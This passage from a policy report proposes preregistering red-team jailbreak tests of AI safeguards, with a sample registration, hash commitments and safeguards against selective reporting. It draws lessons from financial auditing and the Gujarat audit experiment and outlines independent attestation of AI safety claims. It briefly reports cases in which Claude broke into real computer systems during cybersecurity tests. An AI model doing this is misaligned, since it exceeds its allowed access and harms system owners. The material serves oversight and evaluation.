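Medical journal editors could enforce registration by rejecting papers on unregistered trials, but AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, without needing an editor's approval. Large customers, insurers and governments could partly fill the editors' role by treating any unregistered robustness score as preliminary. Governments could also make registration a condition of their contracts to buy AI systems. Carro and colleagues suggest using their protocol this way.

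### A sample registration

The registration below is for an invented model. Its numbers are illustrations and not recommended standards.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With all production safeguards on, none of 12 expert teams will find a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of Model X within 40 hours |
| System version | Release candidate 3, frozen on March 1, 2027, with listed versions of the model, classifiers, content policy and account monitoring; ordinary customer accounts |
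| Harm domain | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities without permission; 60 test requests, written by an outside organisation and unknown to the developer and the teams |
| Testers' skill and hours | 12 teams of two professionals who have each broken a leading model before but have not worked on this one; 40 hours per person; fixed pay; a written description of the safeguards but no live feedback from them; no sharing of findings between teams |
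| Attempt budget | Unlimited attempts during the 40 hours; five replacement accounts per team if monitoring leads to bans; up to two techniques per team submitted for scoring, with three attempts at each of the 60 requests |
| Grading rubric | Two outside experts grade each answer without knowing which team produced it, and a third settles disagreements; an answer is harmful if it would help a competent attacker with the task, even if it is incomplete |
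| Success threshold | A technique is a universal jailbreak if it gets a harmful answer to at least 45 of the 60 requests; the claim holds only if no team finds one |
| Stopping rule | Each team continues until it finds a universal jailbreak or runs out of hours or submissions; the developer cannot add, replace or drop teams |
| Result that blocks release | Three or more teams succeed; if one or two do, the developer withdraws the claim and publishes its reasons before any release |
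| Promise to publish | The number of successful teams, the hours each one took and all departures from the plan, within 30 days of the last session, even if the developer cancels the release; the techniques stay confidential |

This test would take up to 960 hours of work, slightly less than Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5. But readers would learn more from a clean result, because they could count 12 separate trials. If none of the 12 teams succeeded, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of comparable teams would succeed. That limit is still loose, and the developer would need about 60 teams to bring it down to 5%.

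The developer can also calculate in advance how strict its release rule is. If 40% of comparable teams could break the product within 40 hours, at least three of the 12 teams would succeed about 92% of the time, and the rule would block the release. If only 10% could, the rule would block the release about 11% of the time. A critic who thinks the rule is too lenient can say so before the test, when the developer doesn't yet know whether a stricter rule would block the release.

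Blocking a release after a single successful attack would be stricter, but it might block every release, since the UK institute's experts have broken the safeguards of even well-protected models. A developer that expects to fail a strict rule will probably not register one. A more lenient rule that the developer must follow publicly could restrain it more than a strict rule that it quietly reinterprets.

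Registration also takes effort. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists found that it caused stress and lengthened projects but recommended it overall. AI launch schedules are tight, and SecureBio had only four days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its preliminary findings. However, 12 teams working in parallel could finish the sample test in a week or two, and a developer could reuse most of the plan for its next model.

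### Leaving the attacks open

Red-teamers have to improvise, so listing their attacks in advance would turn an adaptive test into a much weaker fixed one. The sample registration therefore specifies how long the teams work and how experts score the outcome, but leaves the choice of attacks to the teams.

The teams may also find something the plan didn't anticipate. For example, a technique might work on only 40 of the 60 requests, too few to count as universal, but those 40 might include all the most dangerous ones. The developer should publish this as an unplanned finding, and it would be a good reason to delay the release even though the registered claim still holds. But if a team does find a universal jailbreak, the developer shouldn't defend the claim by pointing out afterwards that the answers were slow or badly written. Good and bad surprises are treated differently because the developer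 already has an incentive to look for good ones.

A developer can also register an easy test. It could hire beginners, give them two hours and truthfully report that it followed its plan, much as a drug company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor. Registration doesn't prevent this, but it at least lets readers see how many hours and attempts the testers were allowed.

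A red team's skill is hard to judge, because people with very different levels of ability can be called "experts". The preregistered plan could require each team to spend its first day attacking an older model whose safeguards outsiders have already broken. If most teams failed to break the older model, their failure to break the new one would be weak evidence that its safeguards work.

### Sealed plans and hashes

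Parts of a plan could help attackers, because the 60 test requests show which tasks the developer considers most dangerous, and a detailed rubric may describe what a useful harmful answer contains. The rest of the sample registration could be public from the start, since knowing the number of teams or the stopping rule doesn't help anyone break a model.

A developer could deposit the sensitive parts of its registration with a trusted third party, which would confirm that it received the sealed material before the test and that the final report matches it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for reports, in which the developer leaves out hazardous details, gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the published report. The third party must be free to speak publicly, which is not guaranteed. US officials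 reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The third party also needs good security, because a collection of sealed plans would interest attackers.

A developer can also prove that a plan is unchanged without initially showing it to anyone. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, which converts a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that gives the same string. On the day of registration, the developer publishes

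*h* = *H*(*r* + *plan*),

where *H* is the hash function, *r* is a long random number and the plus sign means joining the two together. After the test, the developer reveals *r* and the plan, and anyone can recompute *h* and check that it matches. Without *r*, an outsider who knew most of the plan could guess the rest, for example by hashing the text with every plausible threshold until one matched.

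The developer can hash each part of the plan separately, then reveal the claim, budget and thresholds to everyone but the test requests only to the trusted body. The registration should also include a date for revealing the plan, because readers learn nothing from a hash if the developer never reveals what it hashed.

### Depositing many plans and revealing one

A hash proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Suppose a developer deposits ten hashed plans, each for a different test of a mediocre safeguard, and each test has a 20% chance of a favourable result by luck. If the tests are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one will give a favourable result. The developer can reveal the plan for that test, keep the other nine secret and truthfully say that it registered the test in advance.

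To prevent this, the registry has to publish how many plans each developer has deposited for each model and harm domain, with their dates. It should also list every plan whose opening date has passed without a report. A developer may have a good reason to abandon a test, such as cancelling the product, but it would have to give that reason publicly. Readers could also see from the count whether a developer that reported nothing had planned a test.

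The count works only if developers can't spread their plans across several registries or file some under a contractor's name. Customers and governments could address this by recognising only plans filed in one named registry under the model's name.

### When the safeguards change

Developers often change their safeguards after a test, usually for good reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A registration limited to the original version would not cover the product that customers receive.

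Before it retests, the developer should therefore file a dated amendment stating what it changed and why. The retest should include the jailbreaks that worked before and give new teams the full 40 hours. Replaying the old jailbreaks alone would show only that the developer had fixed those. The final report should give the results for every version, including the ones that failed.

Without that last rule, a developer could keep retesting until it got a clean result by chance. If each comparable team has a 10% chance of breaking the product and the developer's changes make no real difference, one run of the sample test has a 28% chance of a clean result, and three runs have a 63% chance of at least one. Readers who see all three results can take the repeated testing into account.

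After launch, a developer sometimes has to fix a serious flaw within hours. It should deploy the fix without waiting for a new registration, and label its published score as belonging to the earlier version until it can retest. It should label the score the same way when it loosens a safeguard.

### Tests run before registration

An AI developer can run a jailbreak test privately, see that the result is good and then register the same test as if it were new. A drug company that files its plan before the first patient joins a trial can't have seen the trial's results, because no patients have been treated yet.

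Researchers who use language models to label data can easily p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they register the whole procedure, along with a rule for selecting a future model, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist when they register, they can't try out analyses on it beforehand.

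The team tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots weren't yet available, so the team assumed that people had written all the reviews. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time.

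The team used 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording and technical settings. It counted a configuration as favourable to a dishonest researcher if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diary pairs.

The team ran the tasks on 14 existing models, registered its plan on March 25, 2026, and then tested six models released later. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 favourable configurations in the review task (74%) failed to carry over to the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%). Only the test on Grok 4.20, the first of the six later models, was confirmatory, and the team treated the other five as exploratory follow-ups. Seven configurations had been favourable on the model before Grok 4.20, and six of them failed to carry over to it.

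These figures are less impressive than they look, because most configurations weren't favourable on any given model. In the diary task, about 76% of all usable results fell below the threshold, by a count from the paper's table, so a configuration that had worked on one model failed on the next about as often as any other. Many of the favourable results were probably flukes, since 53 out of 100 is well within the range of chance. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59. In the review task, favourable configurations carried over 26% of the time, while only about 12% of all usable results were favourable, so some configurations do seem to work on more than one model.

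Lucky results should also tend to disappear when someone repeats a jailbreak test with new material, although neither task tested safeguards. A developer wants to make a claim about its own model rather than whichever model comes out next, so it can't copy the proposal exactly. The closest equivalent would be to register the test before the release candidate exists. But the developer can still try the test on late training versions, which usually resemble the final model closely.

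The sample registration makes rehearsals less useful by requiring test requests that the developer hasn't seen and teams that haven't worked on the model. The developer could still hire other teams, run a similar test privately and register the official one only if the rehearsal went well. The registration form should therefore include a list, signed by a senior executive, of all earlier tests of the model and its close predecessors in the same harm domain. A developer that hid a rehearsal would then be making a false statement, which is usually legally riskier than saying nothing. Someone with access to the company's internal records would still have to check the list.

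## What financial auditing shows about independent examiners

Financial auditors inspect company records that outsiders can't see and tell the public whether the company's claims about them are accurate. Someone checking an AI developer's list of earlier tests would have to do much the same. Since the 1930s, US law has required listed companies to hire and pay an outside auditor, so auditors have long experience of examining the companies that pay them.

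### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed opinion by an independent examiner on whether a specific claim is true by stated criteria. The company's managers first make the claim in writing, for example that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. The criteria are rules that exist before the examination, such as generally accepted accounting principles in the United States. The examiner works out where the claim is most likely to be wrong, then gathers evidence by counting stock, confirming bank balances and tracing payments.

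Finally, the examiner signs an opinion. It is clean if the examiner agrees with the claim, qualified if they agree except on a stated point, and adverse if they reject the claim. If they could not get enough evidence to decide, they issue a disclaimer.

Examiners offer different levels of assurance. Suppose a company says the stock in its warehouses was worth $10 million at the end of the year.

| Type of work | What the examiner does | What the report states | What a reader can conclude |
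|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance (an audit or examination) | Counts a sample of the stock, checks prices against invoices and tests the company's records | In the examiner's opinion, the figure is fairly stated | The figure is very probably free of large errors |
| Limited assurance (a review) | Questions managers and compares the figure with sales and earlier years | The examiner found nothing to suggest that the figure needs a significant change | The figure is plausible, but a hidden error could easily remain |
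| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out only the steps agreed with the client, such as counting 50 particular pallets | 48 of the 50 pallets matched the records | Two pallets were wrong, and the reader has to judge what that means for the rest |

All three let the company say that an outside firm checked its stock. A company with something to hide would prefer the third, because it can help choose which pallets the firm checks.

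A clean audit opinion means only that the auditor agrees a company's accounts follow the rules, but investors take it to mean that the company won't suddenly fail. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe this "expectations gap" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

### Why auditors may favour their clients

Under the auditee-pays model, the organisation being examined chooses and pays its examiner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of auditing's problems to this arrangement. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants acknowledges that it puts pressure on auditors but maintains that they can be independent enough for the public to rely on them.

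Moore and colleagues cite research that found companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to write one. Some firms also offer a cheap audit in the hope of selling the client more profitable services later. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Auditors often go on to work for their clients, and may not want to offend a future employer.

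Partners at a large firm can still face this pressure, even though no single client matters much to the firm. If a firm has 500 equal clients and each partner looks after five, losing one costs the firm 0.2% of its revenue and the partner a fifth of their business.

The evidence that these pressures lower audit quality was weaker than the argument suggests, at least when Moore and colleagues reviewed it. They found only indirect evidence about hiring and firing. Some studies concluded that high consulting fees biased auditors, but others disputed this.

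### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after it lowered the profits it had reported for earlier years by about $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounts. Staff had moved back and forth between the two companies. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

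Andersen had failed earlier with another client, Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. WorldCom, also a client, later reduced its reported profits by $9 billion. False accounts don't prove that an auditor was biased, because dishonest managers can deceive an impartial one, but regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide Waste Management's true figures.

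In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to ban auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The large audit firms lobbied against the plan, members of Congress pressured the SEC, and it settled for making companies disclose the fees. Disclosure let investors see the conflict of interest but did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

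The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act banned auditors from selling many consulting services to audit clients and required a new lead partner on each audit after five years. It also gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of hiring the auditor.

Moore and colleagues thought the rules on independence would improve appearances more than substance. Auditors could still sell tax services to their audit clients, and the new board could grant exemptions from the consulting ban. The partner on an audit had to rotate, but the firm could keep the same client indefinitely, and the client still paid for the audit.

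### What the oversight board's inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection. Inspectors examine parts of selected audits and record a "Part I.A deficiency" if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence for it. The accounts may still have been correct, just as a safeguard may be strong even if its testers skipped half the attacks.

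Inspectors reviewed 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of those audits that had a deficiency.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
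| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The next two largest US firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33%, much worse than the Big Four (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). In a separate programme, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. Even so, more than two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors regularly find auditors approving accounts without enough evidence.

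The Big Four's sharp improvement in PCAOB inspections has attracted suspicion. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall in their deficiency rate at one in 14,000. He calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.

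Firms can challenge draft findings in confidence, and Kramer suspects that some persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. He admits that this is speculation. Special treatment for the Big Four would not explain why deficiency rates also fell steeply at small firms with little political influence, though inspectors could have become more lenient with almost everyone. In October, the PCAOB's chairman said that the board was trying to find out what had caused the results.

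That chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held senior positions there, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. His background doesn't show that he favoured EY, but Kramer points out that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether he stayed out of decisions about EY's report, which would have been an easy way to reassure people.

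The board's position has also weakened. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

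Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that the board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024. The board's new strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the board has also proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

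Public companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't punish the board for a bad report by taking its business elsewhere. But the SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget, and cut the fee by 18.4% for 2026, CFO Dive reported. An overseer that is independent of the firms it inspects can still depend for its budget on a government that wants it to do less.

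### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Companies that sell bonds usually pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Bias is easier to measure in ratings than in audits, because researchers can directly compare two ratings of the same bond and use later defaults to see which was closer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies of bias in ratings.

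Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's business-oriented ratings team was less accurate than the internal team that monitored the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a general lack of expertise there can't explain the difference.

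Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A constant difference in method would not produce that pattern, but companies that bring in a lot of business may also be harder to rate, which could explain it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) note in a draft of the same paper that 80% of the collateralised debt obligations that Standard & Poor's gave its top rating in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. Conflicts of interest may have contributed, but this figure is weaker evidence of their effect because many people with no ratings to sell also misjudged the American housing market.

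Competition can make the problem worse, because an issuer can approach several rating agencies and use the highest rating. In a theoretical model by Bolton and colleagues, inflated ratings are especially likely when the issuer pays part of the fee after seeing the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay in advance. This removed one way to reward a good rating, but issuers could still choose the agency.

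### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on changing how examiners are chosen and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years.

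The old system's rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen had supported compulsory rotation of this kind in the United States, but Congress left it out of Sarbanes-Oxley.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

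Researchers randomly chose 233 of the experiment's 473 plants for the new system, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, which had to accept it, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool raised for the study. Some people also propose paying AI auditors this way.

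Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

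Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings at these plants met the standard, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. The new system reduced this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors still seem to have understated their readings, since their particle results clustered below the limit more than the colleges' did.

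Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself to address the possibility that better auditors had simply preferred the new system. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The same firms, with the same expertise, gave less favourable reports when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work.

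About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator's threats were credible because it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

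The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor was paid, and whether anyone checked the readings. In the second year it also added bonuses for accuracy. The results therefore show that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed or whether any part would have worked alone. They don't show that paying examiners from a central pool is enough to make them honest. The auditors' fee nearly doubled, and the repeat measurements might have improved their reports even if the plants had continued to pay.

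Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes support one another. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. They have some evidence that the bonuses helped, because the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one.

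### Unconscious bias, reputation and liability

Moore and colleagues argue that most biased auditors don't know they are biased. They cite research showing that professionals, like laypeople, scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Auditors also judge accounts that someone else prepared, and people are more willing to approve a self-serving proposal than to make one themselves.

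Small concessions can then grow. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who accepts a borderline accounting practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering it up together.

Defenders of the profession reply that audit firms have strong reasons to resist pressure from clients. A firm sells its credibility, so after a scandal it can lose other clients and have to pay damages in court. Moore and colleagues accept that firms want to avoid these losses but doubt that the threat is strong enough, since an angry client is an immediate problem and a lawsuit may never come. In 1995, Congress also weakened the threat of lawsuits by limiting many auditors' liability in securities cases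 to their own share of the blame.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether auditors can judge their own risk. Suppose that objecting to a client's accounts carries a 25% chance of losing $20 million in future fees, an expected cost of $5 million. If being caught approving false accounts would cost the firm $500 million, it should object whenever the chance of being caught exceeds 1%. If that chance is actually 3%, an auditor who estimates it correctly will object, but one who has talked themselves into believing it is 0.5% will approve the accounts unless the penalty exceeds $1 billion.

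Andersen shows how large the penalty can be. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and its audit business collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. The risk of ruin had not kept Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. But one failure is weak evidence of how many other auditors the same risk keeps honest, because nobody reports the scandals it prevents.

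*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work even though the general standard was low. These auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates were imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that good auditors used their reputations to protect selected clients from the regulator's attention. If so, a good reputation was valuable to an auditor but didn't force bad auditors out of the market.

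The false readings in Gujarat look deliberate. Auditors who honestly gave plants the benefit of the doubt would probably not produce so many results just under the limit, or charge less than the measurements cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence about corruption than about unconscious bias. Duflo and colleagues present it partly as a test of whether auditors with close ties to clients can respond to better incentives, but random assignment also weakened those ties, so Moore and colleagues could have predicted the same improvement.

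Laboratory experiments give more direct support for unconscious bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. But participants in an experiment have much less to lose than an audit firm, and might try harder to be objective if a mistake could ruin them.

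Penalties do little to reduce honest bias, but unannounced repeat measurements can expose an error whether or not the auditor intended it. These checks require something a second examiner can measure again. A college can take another sample from the same chimney, but two honest accountants may disagree about the value of a long-term contract. Safeguard tests fall between these two cases because a second red team can attack the same version of a model but won't try exactly the same things.

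## Independent attestation of AI safeguards

An independent examiner could attest to a claim about safeguards much as an auditor attests to a company's accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but both keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and publish. So far, the published results mostly concern risks other than jailbreaks.

### Attesting one claim

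Suppose a developer claims that its expert testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. The examiner must first make the claim specific enough to be proved false. The claim should name the product version and the harm domain, define a universal jailbreak, and state who counts as an expert and whether time spent reading documents counts as testing. If the developer registered the test in advance, the plan already contains these definitions. An executive then signs the claim, and the examiner works through six steps.

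| Step | Access the examiner needs | What would prevent a clean opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the system version | Version records for the model, classifiers, content policy and account monitoring, and engineers who can explain them | Testers spent many of the hours on an earlier or stricter version |
| Inspect all test logs | Every log, including those of cancelled and unpublished runs, plus invoices, computing records and bug reports to check them against | A missing run or an unreported universal jailbreak |
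| Regrade a sample | The attack prompts and full answers, in a secure room, and specialists cleared to read them | Enough missed harmful answers to make some technique a universal jailbreak |
| Run fresh attacks | The same accounts and information as the original testers, and written protection from bans and lawsuits | A new team quickly finds a universal jailbreak |
| Check the deployed system | Production settings, and customer accounts that the developer can't recognise as the examiner's | Customers receive weaker safeguards than the testers faced |
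| Set an expiry condition | Notice of later changes and newly reported jailbreaks | The developer won't agree to give notice |

The version tested matters because developers often change a model while testers are attacking it. If the testers spent 250 hours on each of four versions, they attacked the one now on sale for only 250 hours. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers of its o3 model both early versions and the final launch candidates. An examiner would want to know how the testers divided their time between these versions.

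The logs come from the developer, so the examiner needs another way to discover what is missing from them. Financial auditors trace payments in both directions, from the invoices to the accounts and back. The examiner could similarly start with the red-teamers' invoices. If the invoices add up to 1,400 hours and the developer reports 1,000, the developer has to explain the other 400. The explanation may be innocent, such as work on a different product. In-house testers don't send invoices, so for them the examiner would have to rely on computing records and interviews.

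Even an honest developer can lose track of its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That was too many for people to read, so Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An examiner should search at least part of such a collection with different software, in case the developer's model tends to overlook the same things as its staff.

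Regrading a random sample isn't enough. Suppose the developer's grader marked 20,000 answers harmless, and the examiner rechecks a random 500 of them and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, the true share of harmful answers among the 20,000 is probably below 0.6%. That still allows up to about 120 harmful answers, which could include every answer from two techniques that each worked on all 60 requests in a test set.

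The examiner should therefore also regrade every technique that came close to the threshold. With a grader as strict as FAR.AI's, a technique that worked on 75% of requests would score only about 57%. If 75% is the threshold for a universal jailbreak, the examiner should regrade every technique that scored above about 50%.

Unlike the other checks, fresh attacks test how hard the product is to break, and customers will read the claim as a statement about this. The claim itself concerns what testers found in the past, so a new jailbreak wouldn't make it false. But if a new team succeeds in an afternoon, the examiner should report this prominently and refuse to give a clean opinion. The examiner also has to hire enough teams, because if 20% of comparable teams could break the product, there would still be a 33% chance that five teams all failed.

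After launch, the examiner can open ordinary accounts and send requests that the tested version blocked. If the product answers them, the developer has either loosened a safeguard or given that type of account weaker safeguards. These checks should be unannounced, like the repeat measurements at factories in Gujarat.

An opinion should expire on a fixed date, and earlier if the developer changes the model, loosens a safeguard or learns of a universal jailbreak. But if every fix immediately cancelled the opinion, developers would have a reason to delay fixes. The examiner could instead mark the opinion as provisional for two weeks while it checks the change.

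The examiner might give reasonable assurance that qualified testers spent 1,000 hours on the named version, and that the complete logs contain no universal jailbreak by the stated definition. The examiner would not give assurance that nobody will ever find one. Even this modest opinion would rule out most of the ways described so far in which a developer can mislead with a true statement.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

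*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. The proposed audits would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit covers | Is it feasible? |
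|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes; it is the peak of current practice and the recommended starting point for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
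| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The six steps above need access closer to AAL-2, because an examiner who trusts the developer to hand over every log can't detect a hidden test. But the steps cover only one claim, while an AAL-2 audit would also look at, for example, how the company makes safety decisions and how well it protects its models from theft.

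Neither would reliably catch a developer determined to cheat. The developer could run a test on machines that the examiner doesn't know about and, if the results were damaging, keep the test out of every record. To rule this out, an auditor would probably need to account for all the developer's computing hardware, which helps explain why the top level is not yet achievable. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research on the missing methods.

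At the higher levels, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings and training, as well as the company's meeting minutes and allocation of computing power. To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise material that the company can't share directly. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

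To protect auditors' independence, the plan would require them to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The plan treats alternatives to payment by the audited company as urgent but doesn't choose one in its main recommendations.

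Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would probably gain work and influence if audits became standard. That interest doesn't undermine the reasons they give, but someone without it should check their view that AAL-2 is achievable soon.

### Who examines developers now

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. On October 15, the company announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the material to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) reports that six people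 from METR have this access and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations will examine its models' alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

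Government testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, don't need developers' fees, but they depend largely on developers for access to unreleased models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | The government runs the institute; developers decide whether to give it early access |
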